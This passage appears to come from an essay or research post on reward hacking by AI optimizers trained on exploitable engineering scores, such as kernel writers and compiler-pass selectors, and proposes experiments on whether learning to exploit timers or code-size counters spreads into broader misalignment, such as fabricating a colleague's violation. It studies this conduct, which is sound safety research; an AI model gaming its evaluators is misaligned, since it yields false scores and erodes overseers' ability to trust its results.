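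The main concern is systems that train a general language model on an exploitable engineering score, such as Kevin, CUDA-L1 and the GPT-5 kernel writer. In these systems, fixing the evaluator also protects the model from broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of their tasks with the loopholes closed, and those models stayed much less misaligned than the ones that learned to hack. Inoculation prompting may limit the spread of misalignment, but it doesn't correct the false scores.

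### What evidence would change minds

The existing evidence best supports judging each optimizer by what it can access, with an added condition for general models that learn from their scores. A chip placer with a bad proxy makes worse chips, which reduces its benefit but not human control over it, so the argument that narrow AI is controllable still holds quite well. That argument is much weaker for coding agents that run in the same environment as their evaluators, even though people use them for equally specific jobs.

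People who see gaming as an ordinary fault should worry more if a false result passes an independent sign-off and causes serious harm in service, or if an optimizer with a bounded engineering task tampers with something outside its evaluator to raise its score. They should also worry more if the share of exploits that get past fixed checks rises steadily as models improve. Teams could measure that share by giving models of different strengths the same tasks with the same planted loopholes, then reading a random sample of the accepted outputs by hand.

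If general models learned to exploit kernel timers or code-size counters over long training runs and their behavior on other tasks did not change, that should reassure people who see gaming as a sign of deeper trouble. The published tests mostly use deliberately broken programming exercises. A training run like Kevin's, with the model tested on Jose and Stastny's scenarios before and after, would be much closer to real engineering.

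One weakness of focusing on reach is that limiting a model's outputs might not limit what it learns. Compiler-R1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to choose among compiler passes, is a good system for testing this. Researchers could give it a code-size counter with a loophole, such as a pass order that makes the counter miss part of the program, and train it until it used the loophole regularly. If the model then invented a colleague's violation in the trading scenario more often than before, restricting its actions during training would not have been enough. If only its choice of passes changed, a general model could do a narrow job fairly safely as long as engineers also kept its outputs narrow.
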